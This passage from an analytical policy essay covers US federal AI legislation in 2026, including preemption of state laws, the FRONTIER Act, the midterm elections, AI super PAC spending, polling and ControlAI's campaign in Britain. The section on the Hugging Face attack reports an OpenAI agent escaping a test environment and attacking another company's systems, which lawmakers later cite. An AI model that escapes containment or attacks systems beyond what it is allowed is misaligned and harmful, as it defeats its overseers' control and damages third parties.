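In exchange for these duties, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated the sale and use of AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy, employment and product liability would have stayed in force. The draft would have displaced AB 2013, part of SB 942, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Trahan's staff preferred to call the last three "federalized", because the draft adopted similar rules and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Roll Call pointed out that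 the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

Trump's order had singled out Colorado's law, but the clause would probably have left most of it in place because the law mainly concerns the use of AI. The state laws at stake were those about catastrophic risk, so the people most worried about catastrophe had the most to lose or gain.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credited the states with serious work but argued that AI's risks cross state lines, and that only a framework written by both parties would survive a change of government. The first point is reasonable, particularly for frontier models, because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous wherever its maker was based. The expiry date also addressed part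 of the objection, since Congress would have had to return to the subject within three years.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the minimum set by states into a maximum, and noted that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify restricting states. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

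Much of this disagreement is about what Congress would do next, since AI could change a great deal in three years. If Congress responded quickly to new dangers, a federal standard would be better than three similar state laws, but if it did nothing, states would have lost the power to respond. Experience supports the sceptics on that point, since Congress did nothing after the hearings of 2018 and 2023, though states had also removed the strongest provisions from their own bills.

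### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan announced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said in the announcement that an advanced system had escaped its developer's tests "just this week". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

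The incident gave the bill's sponsors a reason to hurry, but it cannot have produced the bill, because the draft was seven weeks older and the California law behind it was older still. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models and wanted a committee to vote on the bill in September. The proposed rules are better evidence of the incident's influence, since they addressed exactly what had gone wrong.

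The FRONTIER Act scaled a developer's duties to its size and took account of its spending on AI research. It kept the single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* again objected to the preemption, and criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

On 16 September 2026, ten House members from both parties, led by Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia, asked House leaders for urgent action. They wrote that Congress should respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) attributes the request to the attacks on Hugging Face and to later warnings from leaders and researchers at AI companies about "societal and existential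 risks". A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off much of that month's alarm. Barbara Comstock had quoted Musk at a 2018 hearing and then turned to jobs and privacy, whereas the ten members cited warnings of existential risk and asked for laws on that subject.

They also mentioned dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had approved. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Congressional leaders had not yet chosen among these proposals.

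The main federal proposals of 2026 combined safety rules and preemption in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would do about frontier models | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits and licensed outside evaluators | Displace laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | Set a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk |
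| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models | Override state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, House outline, November | Safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Set a minimum that states can exceed |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a Senate draft that would have let the federal government stop a model's release. Newsom, Hochul and Biden had all declined to create that power. The draft combined the strictest federal rule with a provision companies wanted, which would have overridden state laws.

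### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Hashim (2026) reported the next morning, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He expected Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within months, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

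Trump could still veto it, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill after such a midterm defeat, but admitted that nothing about him was certain.

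New proposals followed within weeks. On 19 November, Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", using the terms of the preemption dispute, and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models hacked other companies' systems, and Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three were still consulting experts on the text of the bill.

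On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. As governor in 2017, Hickenlooper had pressed Musk to say what a regulator should do, and afterward could not stop thinking about Musk's warning. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he asked for outside evaluation of models, rules on cyberattacks and biological risks, and a select committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems by themselves, to keep them from advancing beyond human control. Good had described this danger in 1965, and the White House had set it aside in 2016.

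Hickenlooper's letter also mentioned young people's careers, electricity bills, farmers' water, inequality and war, so readers cannot tell from it which worry moved him most. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). For the first time, senators were competing for a leadership post partly on how they would regulate AI.

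How the Senate should conduct its work on AI was also in dispute. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blamed Schumer's private 2023 Insight Forums for a lost opportunity and wanted the next round of work done in public. In early December, Democrats were still working out their plans, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the elections might bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

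### Campaign money

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who sat in Congress. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races. The larger network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

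Their largest fight was over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Industry money may have helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

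The results do not support as clear a contrast between the two networks as Hashim drew. Hashim said that the committees favouring safety had "won big" and concluded that members of Congress would now fear the industry's money less. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, on a night when Republicans lost almost everywhere, and Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The failures do suggest that money could not make voters like AI. In October Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

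### What people were asked, and what they got

In an NBC exit poll cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, a majority of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they chose their members of Congress. The question combined two subjects, so a voter who feared a rogue model and one whose electricity bill had risen would have given the same answer. Asking whether something was a factor also produces higher figures than asking people to name their most important issue. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and Smith wrote that it was rarely the headline issue.

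Earlier polls found support for regulation, but the wording mattered a great deal. In August 2024, 58 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more concerned that it would go too far. Pew's question did not mention any particular rule or its drawbacks. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Because Gallup's question combined the two, some of that support may have been for data security rather than AI safety.

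Poll results on SB 1047 varied widely with the wording of the question, so legislators could cite a poll to support either vote. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions, and about two-thirds supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce told them that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave the state, and only 28 percent supported it.

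Public opinion became law most directly through ballot measures. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures, Stan reported. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger about data centers had also helped Democratic candidates. These campaigns were largely about electricity, water and land, though limits on data centers could also slow the training of frontier models, which would suit people who fear superintelligence.

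State legislatures also responded, with disclosure rules that their governors and at least some companies could accept. A large majority of Americans may favour rules, but Congress does not yet have a majority for any one bill, because general support for regulation does not settle whether federal law should preempt state laws. Companies and many Republicans want a federal law mainly if it overrides the states. Some of the groups most worried about catastrophe opposed bills because they would have overridden state laws, even though the bills contained rules these groups had wanted for years.

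### ControlAI in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit group in London, offered members of Parliament private briefings on the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to support a public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. The statement cited warnings from scientists and company heads and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By its own count, ControlAI gave 140 introductory briefings and won the support of more than 100 parliamentarians.

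If these figures are right, they are strong evidence that a warning about extinction can change what politicians are willing to say. Clinton's staff in 2016 had worried that voters would find the subject strange, and no Swedish politician in Bruinsma and colleagues' sample of articles had written about it. A meeting with a member of Parliament also requires more attention than the emails Schiff and Schiff sent to state legislators. But ControlAI did not choose its meetings at random, so members who were already worried may have been more likely to accept one. A campaign also has an incentive to count its supporters generously.

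In its 2024 election manifesto, published before most of these briefings, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, so ControlAI was asking the government to keep a promise. The government had still not introduced a bill to do so when the number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025. Ministers control most of the Commons time for legislation. A supporter outside the government can sign a statement without having to find time for a bill, negotiate its terms or answer to the companies it would affect.
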